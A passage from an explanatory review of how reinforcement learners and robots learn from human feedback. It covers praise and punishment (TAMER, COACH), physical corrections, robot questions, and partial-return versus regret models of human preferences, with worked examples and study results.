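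Ho then had 118 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximised reward, while others used the feedback to work out which action the trainer thought was correct. The second kind learned the route much better. All of these dogs took a random step 20% of the time. Ho removed the random steps in another experiment with 175 people, and many trainers realised that their dog was trying to get more rewards. Those who succeeded gave smaller rewards along the way, until walking in loops no longer earned the dog extra reward. Of 30 ordinary Q-learning dogs, 26 walked the perfect route at least once, as did all 31 dogs of the best-performing kind that treated feedback as a message. So people can learn to use incentives if the learner is predictable enough for them to see what it is doing. When Ho gave the Q-learning dogs optimistic starting values, which made them try everything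 first, only 2 of 30 succeeded.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment, in which 791 people trained a simulated dog on a row of four tiles with its home at one end. The dog started next to its home but had to learn to go home from every tile, so the trainer had to drive it away first and then teach it to come back. An ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's discount factor. The participants succeeded with about half of the dogs with a discount factor of 0, but with only 22–25% of those with a discount factor of 0.9. This supports Knox and Stone's case for short-sighted learning.

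However, the dogs that took feedback as a message about the correct action also did badly, with success rates of 26–33%. They kept a total or an average of all the feedback for each action, whereas the Q-learning dogs had a learning rate of 0.9, so the latest feedback almost completely replaced what came before. This difference probably mattered because the trainers had to teach the dog to go left and later to go right, and a dog that still counts feedback from the first lesson is slower to learn the second. A learner that people train therefore has to respond quickly when their feedback changes, as well as interpret praise correctly.

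### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it happens. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

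The dog didn't actually learn anything. For two rounds it behaved according to its label (bad, alright or good), and in the third it always took the detour. All participants therefore saw the same first step in the third round, and only their earlier experience of the dog differed. They gave feedback on a scale from −50 to +50. On average, they praised the step when it was an improvement on bad behaviour (+9.8) and punished it when the dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

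MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. V(s) is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. Suppose the dog can take three actions worth 1, 5 and 10. The advantage of the middle one depends on the dog's habits:

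| The dog's usual action | V(s) | Advantage of the middle action | Average feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (worth 1) | 1 | 5 − 1 = +4 | +9.8 |
| Alright (worth 5) | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good (worth 10) | 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −10.8 |

The signs match in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. A dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished it. They may have been punishing the lack of progress, since they had already watched the dog make the same detour twice and ignore their feedback. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that feedback follows this formula.

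The formula also predicts that praise will fade as the dog learns. If the dog takes the best action with probability p and the worst one the rest of the time, V(s) is 1 + 9p and the advantage of the best action is 9 × (1 − p). The advantage falls from 9 when p is 0 to 4.5 when p is 0.5, and to 0 when p is 1. This would explain why Cobot's most devoted user gave less feedback once Cobot had learned what the user liked. But real praise seems to fade more slowly. In one of Ho's experiments, a dog behaved perfectly for seven straight days, yet only 17 of the 41 trainers clearly reduced their rewards, and only three of those stopped giving them.

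MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") around the advantage function. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions. Another part, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. This estimate is a noisy measure of the advantage, so if people's feedback measures the same thing, a person can replace the critic. After each action, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

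Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the person's feedback, π(s, a) is the policy's probability of choosing the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. The learning rate α scales the update. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. For example, suppose a policy stores one preference number for each of two actions and currently chooses each half the time. With α at 0.1, a single +1 raises the probability of the rewarded action from 50% to about 52.5%. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger update, which makes up for how seldom the policy chooses them.

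If feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. This remains true if a generous trainer adds the same bonus to the feedback for every action in a given state.

TAMER and COACH differ most clearly in how they handle weak praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still whenever it saw a ball, pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. To see why, suppose TAMER had predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 would lower its prediction for staying, eventually to below 3. The robot then stops doing the correct thing because its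 trainer praised it less than before. In COACH, any praise makes the behaviour more likely.

With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only three, failing on the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball and then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH was designed for. The team had changed the algorithm after the dog experiment exposed a wrong assumption in earlier ones, but they did not ask recruited participants to train the new version. We don't know from this work how well COACH learns from people whose praise fades slowly or who punish a lack of progress.

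### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback at all, and algorithms handle this differently. COACH leaves its policy unchanged. In the maze experiments, TAMER recorded silence as a feedback value of zero, which lowers the prediction for an action that people usually praise. Loftin and colleagues treated silence as evidence about the trainer. As Ho describes it, their algorithm learns the task while also estimating how often the trainer rewards correct actions and punishes incorrect ones.

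Suppose one trainer praises 90% of correct actions but punishes only 20% of mistakes. This trainer says nothing after 10% of correct actions and 80% of mistakes. If the agent initially thinks an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, silence lowers the chance that it was right from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. If the trainer instead punishes 90% of mistakes and praises only 20% of correct actions, silence raises the chance to 89%. An algorithm that gives silence one fixed meaning will misunderstand one of these two trainers.

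Another approach is to get people to give more feedback. *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, first tested whether it matters that people know they are teaching. Some participants were told that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and others that they were critiquing a recording. The researchers thought that people who knew they were teaching might stop once the agent seemed good enough, or might pay more attention, but the 57 participants gave similar amounts of feedback in both groups, and their agents played about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by more than four to one. Designers apparently have no reason to mislead trainers about their role.

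In the second experiment, one group trained agents that were programmed to choose worse moves when their trainer's feedback became less frequent. A second group trained agents that also played badly at times, but on a schedule copied from someone else's session. A third group trained agents that always chose the move with the highest predicted feedback. Across all 79 participants, the groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and the third group's agents learned more.

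The agent's bad behaviour seemed to attract more feedback only when Knox and colleagues restricted the analysis to people who had trained their agents well. This left 10 people with the reactive agent and 16 with the one that always tried its best, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The restriction was reasonable because a deliberate bad move doesn't stand out if the agent always plays badly. But choosing participants by their results can also create differences between groups, so this is only weak evidence that misbehaving attracts more feedback.

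More feedback doesn't necessarily help the agent. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues let 51 people train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for a week. Some saw a graph of the agent's scores, some saw a graph of its uncertainty about its moves, and the rest saw neither.

| Display | Feedback compared with no graph | Average lines cleared by the final agent |
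|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 927 |
| Scores | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645 |

The extra feedback from the uncertainty group produced no clear improvement, and the differences in lines cleared could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspected that these people had started trying to lower the uncertainty bars instead of teaching the agent to play well. The result also qualifies the earlier one with Sophie's gaze, because it suggests that showing people what an agent is unsure about can change when and how much they respond without making their responses more useful.

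### What remains in recent methods

Like TAMER, Asghari and colleagues' 2026 method for training language models relies on a learned prediction of human judgements, but here people compare two finished answers. This avoids several of the problems with praise and punishment. Someone who likes everything can't distort a comparison, because only the difference between the two scores counts. People also judge each answer against the other, so the model's past performance should affect their judgements less. And because they judge complete answers, the model can't collect extra praise by repeating steps along the way.

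Positive circuits could still occur in other tasks. If comparisons between clips depend only on the difference in total reward, adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change how well a reward function fits comparisons between clips of equal length. But it can change what a far-sighted agent does in a task that ends at a goal, because the agent earns an extra point for every step it delays. A designer who learns rewards from comparisons has to choose this constant or make sure that finishing early doesn't reduce the agent's total reward.

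Researchers still use ratings, although ratings are more susceptible to the effect that MacGlashan and colleagues found. That effect could explain the inconsistent ratings in the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). The raters may have judged each behaviour against what they had just seen, but they may instead have been careless or cared about something the reward function leaves out.

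The regret model of preferences, which came after COACH, also uses the advantage function. It assumes that people compare two clips by how far the choices in each fall short of the best ones available.

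## What did people reveal when they corrected robots or answered their questions?

Pressing a reward button gives a robot little information about what a person wants, so roboticists have also built robots that learn when people demonstrate a task, answer questions or push the robot's arm. These signals are richer, but learning from them means assuming that people demonstrate what they want, can answer whatever a robot asks, and mean every part of a push.

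### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns from demonstrations by finding the reward function that best explains what the person did. If a driver always leaves a long gap to the car in front, for example, the learned reward function favors long gaps. Several research groups had used this method to give autonomous cars their users' driving styles, which makes sense only if people want to be driven the way they drive.

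Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove for 15 to 20 minutes through 14 traffic situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving, because some people in a pilot study had recognised themselves by how they struggled with the simulator's brake and steering.

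Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four tests, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average. Many students didn't realise this. In each test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style was closest. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the one they believed was theirs (1 would be a perfect match), which had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had driven.

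Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. But the students rated preference and similarity together, so they may instead have assumed that a style they liked was their own. Either way, their demonstrations were a poor guide to their preferences.

The evidence that people generally want a more cautious car is weaker. The difference was significant in only two of the four tests, and in one of the other two, the students' own driving was more defensive than the styles they chose. The overall analysis also seems to have treated each student's four answers as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

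The study gave researchers a reason to look for kinds of input other than demonstrations, though it did not include a new algorithm. Basu pursued this in a doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*. The study therefore contributed to later designs, although researchers were already using the most obvious alternative, comparisons between clips.

### Which questions do people find good?

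A robot that can't rely on demonstrations can use active learning, in which it chooses its own questions, usually the ones whose answers should teach it the most. This works only if people are willing and able to answer. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared robots that asked a question at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited one. In this and related work, people disliked a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignored the ones they thought were bad.

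In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) first put people in the robot's position to find out what makes a question good. Twelve participants watched videos of unfamiliar tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and then questioned the experimenter. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions in about 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green. Another 14% were requests for the experimenter to judge an attempt, and only 4% were requests for a demonstration.

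Another 18 people then taught three kitchen skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, which asked two questions about each skill.

| Kind of question | Example | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an attempt | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3 | 10 | 3.3 seconds |
| Give a demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 2 | 3 | 24.1 seconds |
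| Explain a feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 13 | 5 | 7.2 seconds |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. The average time for feature questions drops to 4.1 seconds without the few people who needed the experimenter to repeat the question. Cakmak and Thomaz recommended that robots mainly ask yes-or-no questions about features and use movements to show what they mean.

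These recommendations are reasonable, but the second experiment gives them limited support. Simon asked each kind of question about only one skill, so people's opinions of the question may partly reflect the skill. The researchers also wrote the questions in advance, and Simon didn't learn from the answers, so we don't know whether the questions people found smartest would have taught a robot the most. The study produced design guidelines but did not itself change an algorithm.

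### Why would a robot show two identical clips?

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) is about robots that show people two clips and ask which is better. A popular way to choose the clips was *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Suppose a robot has to work out its owner's favourite speed, which could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. It would ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possibilities, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

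Volume removal can favour such questions because its score doesn't distinguish an informative answer from a random one. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to be either fast or slow, and the robot gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. After the owner answers a question, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability that an owner with that preference would give that answer. Volume removal scores a question by how much total weight the answer is expected to remove.

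If the robot shows two identical clips, the owner picks at random. Each weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the answer removes half of the total weight, yet the robot learns nothing. Now suppose the robot shows a fast clip and a slow one, and the owner picks the one they prefer 95% of the time. After the answer "fast", the weight on preferring fast is 0.475 and the weight on preferring slow is 0.025. The robot has learned a lot, but the answer has again removed exactly half of the total weight. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher on this measure than one with identical options.

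Volume removal had still worked fairly well in practice, because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a different one. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the score with *information gain*:

I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)]

Here Q is the question, q is the answer, and ω is the set of numbers that describes the person's reward function. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty choice and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted, averaged (E) over the possible values of ω. This term is high when people would find the choice difficult, so subtracting it favours questions they can answer.

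| Question | Total weight removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A fast clip and a slow clip | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Both methods are meant to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the person's reward function, but only information gain measures this reduction correctly. Bıyık and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each question, based on factors such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the penalty for every remaining question would exceed the information gained.

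Fifteen people tried the method on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people tried it on a real robot that reached around obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw fewer pairs of clips that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

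This study was a final test, because the researchers had already found the flaw and derived the remedy mathematically. The design drew partly on earlier studies in which difficult questions had frustrated people. The method uses the standard choice formula to calculate how easily someone can answer a question, so if the formula describes a person poorly, the robot will misidentify which questions that person finds easy.

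### What does a push on the arm mean?

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it is moving. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to their original path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective.

Their robot scores a path by a few features, such as its length or its distance from the table, each multiplied by a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the program estimates the path that the person intended and updates the weights:

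θ ← θ + α × [Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ gives the total of each feature along a path, and α is the learning rate. The robot then plans a new path for the rest of the task.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the first user study of this method. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a robot that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table or over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original path. But in each task, the robot could change only one weight, so a clumsy push couldn't teach it about the wrong feature.

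A robot with several adjustable weights doesn't have this protection. Suppose someone pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table but accidentally tilts the cup. The push raises the feature "close to the table" by 0.4 and the feature "tilted cup" by 0.1. If α is 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, so the robot now treats tilting the cup as slightly desirable. The person then has to correct the robot again to undo this.

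The team's 2018 follow-up dealt with this problem. Real users don't make corrections that isolate what they want to change, according to its abstract, which appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. The new rule assumes that each push is about a single feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example, the weight for closeness to the table still rises by 0.2, but the weight for tilting doesn't change. The person can correct the tilt with a later push.

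Losey and colleagues first compared the rules using simulated humans. The rules gave the same result when the simulated human pushed perfectly. When the researchers added random errors and a tendency to pull the cup towards the body, the simulated human had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps under the old rule and 3.56 under the new one. The simulation showed this benefit only because its designers already knew what kind of mistake to include.

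Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the new rule learned weights that were significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle but worse on the height, possibly because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the rule discarded the height change that people had intended.

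The new rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, so it learned more accurately when several things were wrong. The study doesn't show that it saved people effort, because they didn't push significantly less hard or for significantly less time. The researchers had told them how each rule worked, which may have helped them adapt to it.

This case counts as a redesign because the team changed its algorithm in response to how people push, then compared the old and new versions with people. It is less clear how much the first user study contributed. Losey and colleagues say noisy corrections caused unintended learning in some settings, but the first study's tasks couldn't have revealed the problem.

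Later researchers questioned other parts of the update rule. The rule treats each push separately, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that considers how several pushes are related. It also ignores what the robot did before the person stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from an earlier study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

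Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. One assumes that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, and the other assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person intervened. Comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for moment-by-moment comparisons from after it. The moment-by-moment comparisons were especially good for identifying where the person wanted the object to go. A model that used both kinds did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training.

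The earlier study was therefore a source for Wang and Fitzgerald's new design. They tested it only on recorded corrections, so we don't yet know whether a robot that uses the design would need fewer corrections.

### What if the robot lacks the right feature?

All of these update rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. A robot with features for height and cup angle can't represent "keep away from the laptop", so if someone pushes its arm away from a laptop, the robot will explain the push with the features it has and learn something false. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still assumes that one of its possible objectives is correct.

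Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed a way for people to teach the missing feature. The robot first estimates how well its existing features explain a correction, using the rationality parameter β from the choice formula. It takes a low β to mean that a feature is missing, whereas other algorithms would take it to mean that the person chose almost at random. A clumsy push could presumably also produce a low β.

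The robot then asks for *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance is acceptable. The program assumes that the feature gets weaker at every step, so each pair of positions along the trace gives one comparison. Traces in the team's tests averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons (39 × 38 / 2). A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then returns to the original push and adjusts the weight of the new feature, using the one-feature-at-a-time rule from the 2018 study.

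The user study had 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor instead of handling a real one. After some practice, each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. The features they taught were less accurate on average than those the researchers taught, but much closer in accuracy to those than to random features. Bobu and colleagues then combined the participants' features with expert corrections. The resulting reward functions were more accurate than those from a standard method that learned everything from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

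The participants managed to teach features, even though several found the interface frustrating. But the researchers had told them which feature to teach and shown them what it looked like. Someone who pushes a robot away at home has to work out what bothers them and whether the robot already has a feature for it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether people can do this. Their study tested a finished method, while the earlier work on physical corrections informed the design.

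### How do a robot's requests change its teacher?

People learn about the robot as they teach it, although these algorithms treat them as a fixed source of information. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into bins. In some versions, the character moved towards the bin it predicted the teacher would choose. The researchers found that this kind of feedback could improve people's choice of examples and their understanding of what the character had learned. When a real robot used its gaze for the same purpose, the effects were stronger if people knew what the gaze meant. Some of those who didn't know thought the robot was just acknowledging them.

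Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, studied whether a robot's requests could have a similar effect. Many active learners ask for a demonstration wherever they are most uncertain, so the teacher has to jump between unrelated situations. Their algorithm instead asks for demonstrations of increasing difficulty. It starts with one complete demonstration, and the robot practises from a point near the end. After each round of practice from a point on this demonstration, the algorithm adds a starting point ten steps further back. It drops a starting point once the robot succeeds from there at least 70% of the time. Meanwhile, it asks the person for new demonstrations from other places, which also get gradually further from the goal.

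Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 26 people to teach either a robot that used this algorithm or one that used EARLY, a method that requests demonstrations where its uncertainty is greatest. Each person used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. They first gave ten demonstrations from starting points they chose, then ten that the robot requested, and then another ten they chose. Finally, they chose ten demonstrations for a harder version with a second obstacle.

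| Median result | Increasing difficulty | Greatest uncertainty (EARLY) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts while following the robot's requests | 5 | 11 |
| Robot's success rate with demonstrations chosen afterwards | 90% | 0% |
| Improvement over demonstrations chosen before the requests | 15 percentage points | 0 |
| Success rate on the harder task | 45% | 0% |

People in the first group also spent about 60% less time following the robot's requests. All these differences were statistically significant, but they don't all reflect better teaching, because a demonstration that starts near the goal is shorter and offers fewer chances to fail. The groups reported similar workloads, although Hou and colleagues suspected that the awkward joystick had hidden any difference.

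The success rates are harder to interpret because each group's demonstrations trained the algorithm that the group had worked with. In separate simulations with demonstrations from a single expert, the new algorithm had reached 100% on the same task and EARLY only about 40%, so the algorithms could account for much of the gap between 90% and 0%. The improvement from before to after the requests is a fairer measure because the algorithm stays the same. But if EARLY learned almost nothing from these participants' demonstrations, its success rate couldn't have shown an improvement in their teaching. Training the same algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would have separated the effect of the teaching from that of the algorithm.

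The participants' descriptions are more direct evidence that the requests changed how they taught. Eight of the 13 people in the first group noticed that the robot was learning step by step or moving away from the goal, and seven said they then chose increasingly difficult situations themselves. In the EARLY group, only one person recognised that the robot was asking for help where it lacked confidence. Five said they changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot needed help there.

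The study was a final test of the algorithm, but it also produced a finding that a later design could use. The simulations couldn't have produced it because they used a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, which couldn't change in response to what the robot asked for.

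## How do people choose between two examples of behaviour?

The standard formula for algorithms that learn from comparisons between two clips assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. Five years after Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach, another team tested the assumption against real choices and found a model that fits them better.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare examples rather than score them because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. A rater might give a clumsy walk 6 out of 10 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, but would probably rank it above a fall both times. The team observed this difference in consistency but didn't publish a measurement of it.

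They did test whether comparisons are easier for the algorithm to learn from, using the program that answered according to the true reward. In the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the network only had to learn whether a reward was positive or negative, neither kind of answer was consistently better. The program never made mistakes, so these tests can't show how consistent people are.

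Clip length was a compromise. Raters took a while to understand the situation even in very short clips. With longer clips, their judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the team chose the shortest clips for which this was true. The algorithm learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. On the robot tasks, using single frames would have required far more comparisons to get the same results.

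### Real answers and computed answers

The team also compared the contractors' answers with the program's. In most of the eight robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. In most of the seven Atari games, human answers worked as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer of the program's answers. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

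People did better than the program in two tasks. One was Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. This hint was useful, so the designers deserve much of the credit for the result.

The other was Enduro, a racing game. An agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and their agent did better than one that learned directly from the score. The choice formula assumes people don't give credit for progress that hasn't yet earned any reward in the clip, but the contractors did.

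The instructions also told them not to do it. Contractors were supposed to choose the clip in which better things happened, ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". The designers had therefore made the formula's assumption a rule for the contractors, but the Enduro result suggests that they didn't fully follow it.

Each result with human answers came from a single training run, while the results with computed answers were averages of three or five runs, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers also supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks.

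### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, called the total reward inside a clip its *partial return*. They proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V\*(start) − [reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

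Here V\*(start) is the most reward an agent could collect from the clip's first state onwards, and V\*(end) is the most it could still collect after the last one. Regret is 0 if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise. The choice formula keeps its shape, but the clip with the lower regret is now the likely winner:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(A) − regret(B))))

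Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In clip A, the agent is one step from the goal and moves away from it. In clip B, the agent is ten steps from the goal and moves straight towards it.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the goal, before and after | 1, then 2 | 10, then 9 |
| Reward in the clip | −1 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the start | −1 | −10 |
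| Best possible total from the end | −2 | −9 |
| Regret | −1 − (−1 − 2) = 2 | −10 − (−1 − 9) = 0 |

Both clips have a partial return of −1, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Someone who cared only about where the agent ended up would choose A, which finishes seven steps closer to the goal.

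Knox and colleagues also described a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, so partial return favours the first car, while regret favours the second. Regret resembles the advantage function in COACH, except that it compares an action with the best one available instead of with what the learner usually does.

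Under the regret model, when luck is involved, people judge the decision and ignore its outcome, which affects how much an algorithm can learn. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 points on average, and the agent should play safe.

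Someone who compares partial returns without making mistakes gives the same answers whether the prize is 11 or 9, because winning is better than playing safe and playing safe is better than losing. The algorithm therefore can't learn from these answers whether to gamble, however many it collects. Someone who compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the agent loses, and prefers playing safe when the prize is 9.

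Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited supply of regret-based answers always identifies the best behaviour. The proof works because the best clips all have zero regret and every other clip has more. Partial return lacks this guarantee, although people's mistakes can help. If people make more mistakes when two rewards are close, their error rate shows how far apart the rewards are.

### What 50 people preferred

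The researchers needed to know what reward people were using to test which model describes real choices, so they taught participants one. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to direct a delivery van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Some squares had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost another $1.

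Each participant practised on simpler maps and then on the study's map before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The researchers tested each model on people's answers that they had not used to fit it. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to those answers, so lower is better. The last column converts the score back into a typical probability.

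| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task in which bad moves are easy to spot but the best ones are hard to find, so anyone would struggle to answer exactly as the regret model predicts.

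A second analysis gives stronger evidence against partial return. It used only pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, so this difference couldn't explain why people's answers varied. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

They then learned reward functions from the answers and tested how well a van would drive with each one. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly perfect driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often, so its practical benefit was that it needed fewer answers.

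The researchers gave the partial-return model an advantage in the comparison by collecting extra answers, only to help it, about pairs in which one trip ended early. Without those answers, the model produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

The regret model takes more computation because the algorithm has to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers, and this changes with each update. Knox and colleagues calculated in advance how many coins, brick squares and so on each policy in a set would encounter. The algorithm could then quickly estimate how much each policy would earn under a new reward function and use the best ones to approximate V\*. This worked for a small grid with six features, but choosing a suitable set of policies is harder for a complex task.

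The study showed that an assumption was wrong, and the same team tested a replacement on the answers it had already recorded. The team did not recruit new participants to train an agent with the new model. The study's main influence was on later designs.

### What does an algorithm learn if it uses the wrong model?

If people judge by regret, it's surprising that algorithms based on partial return worked so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models give each step a number and compare the two examples' totals. An algorithm finds the numbers that best fit people's answers, whatever those numbers represent. If people judge by regret, each number measures how much worse the step was than the best one available, but an algorithm based on partial return treats it as a reward.

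This mistake is often harmless. In the earlier example, a step towards the goal would get 0 and a step away from it would get −2. An agent that maximises these numbers goes straight to the goal. It may even learn faster than it would from the true rewards, which are −1 for every step and so don't immediately show whether a step was right.

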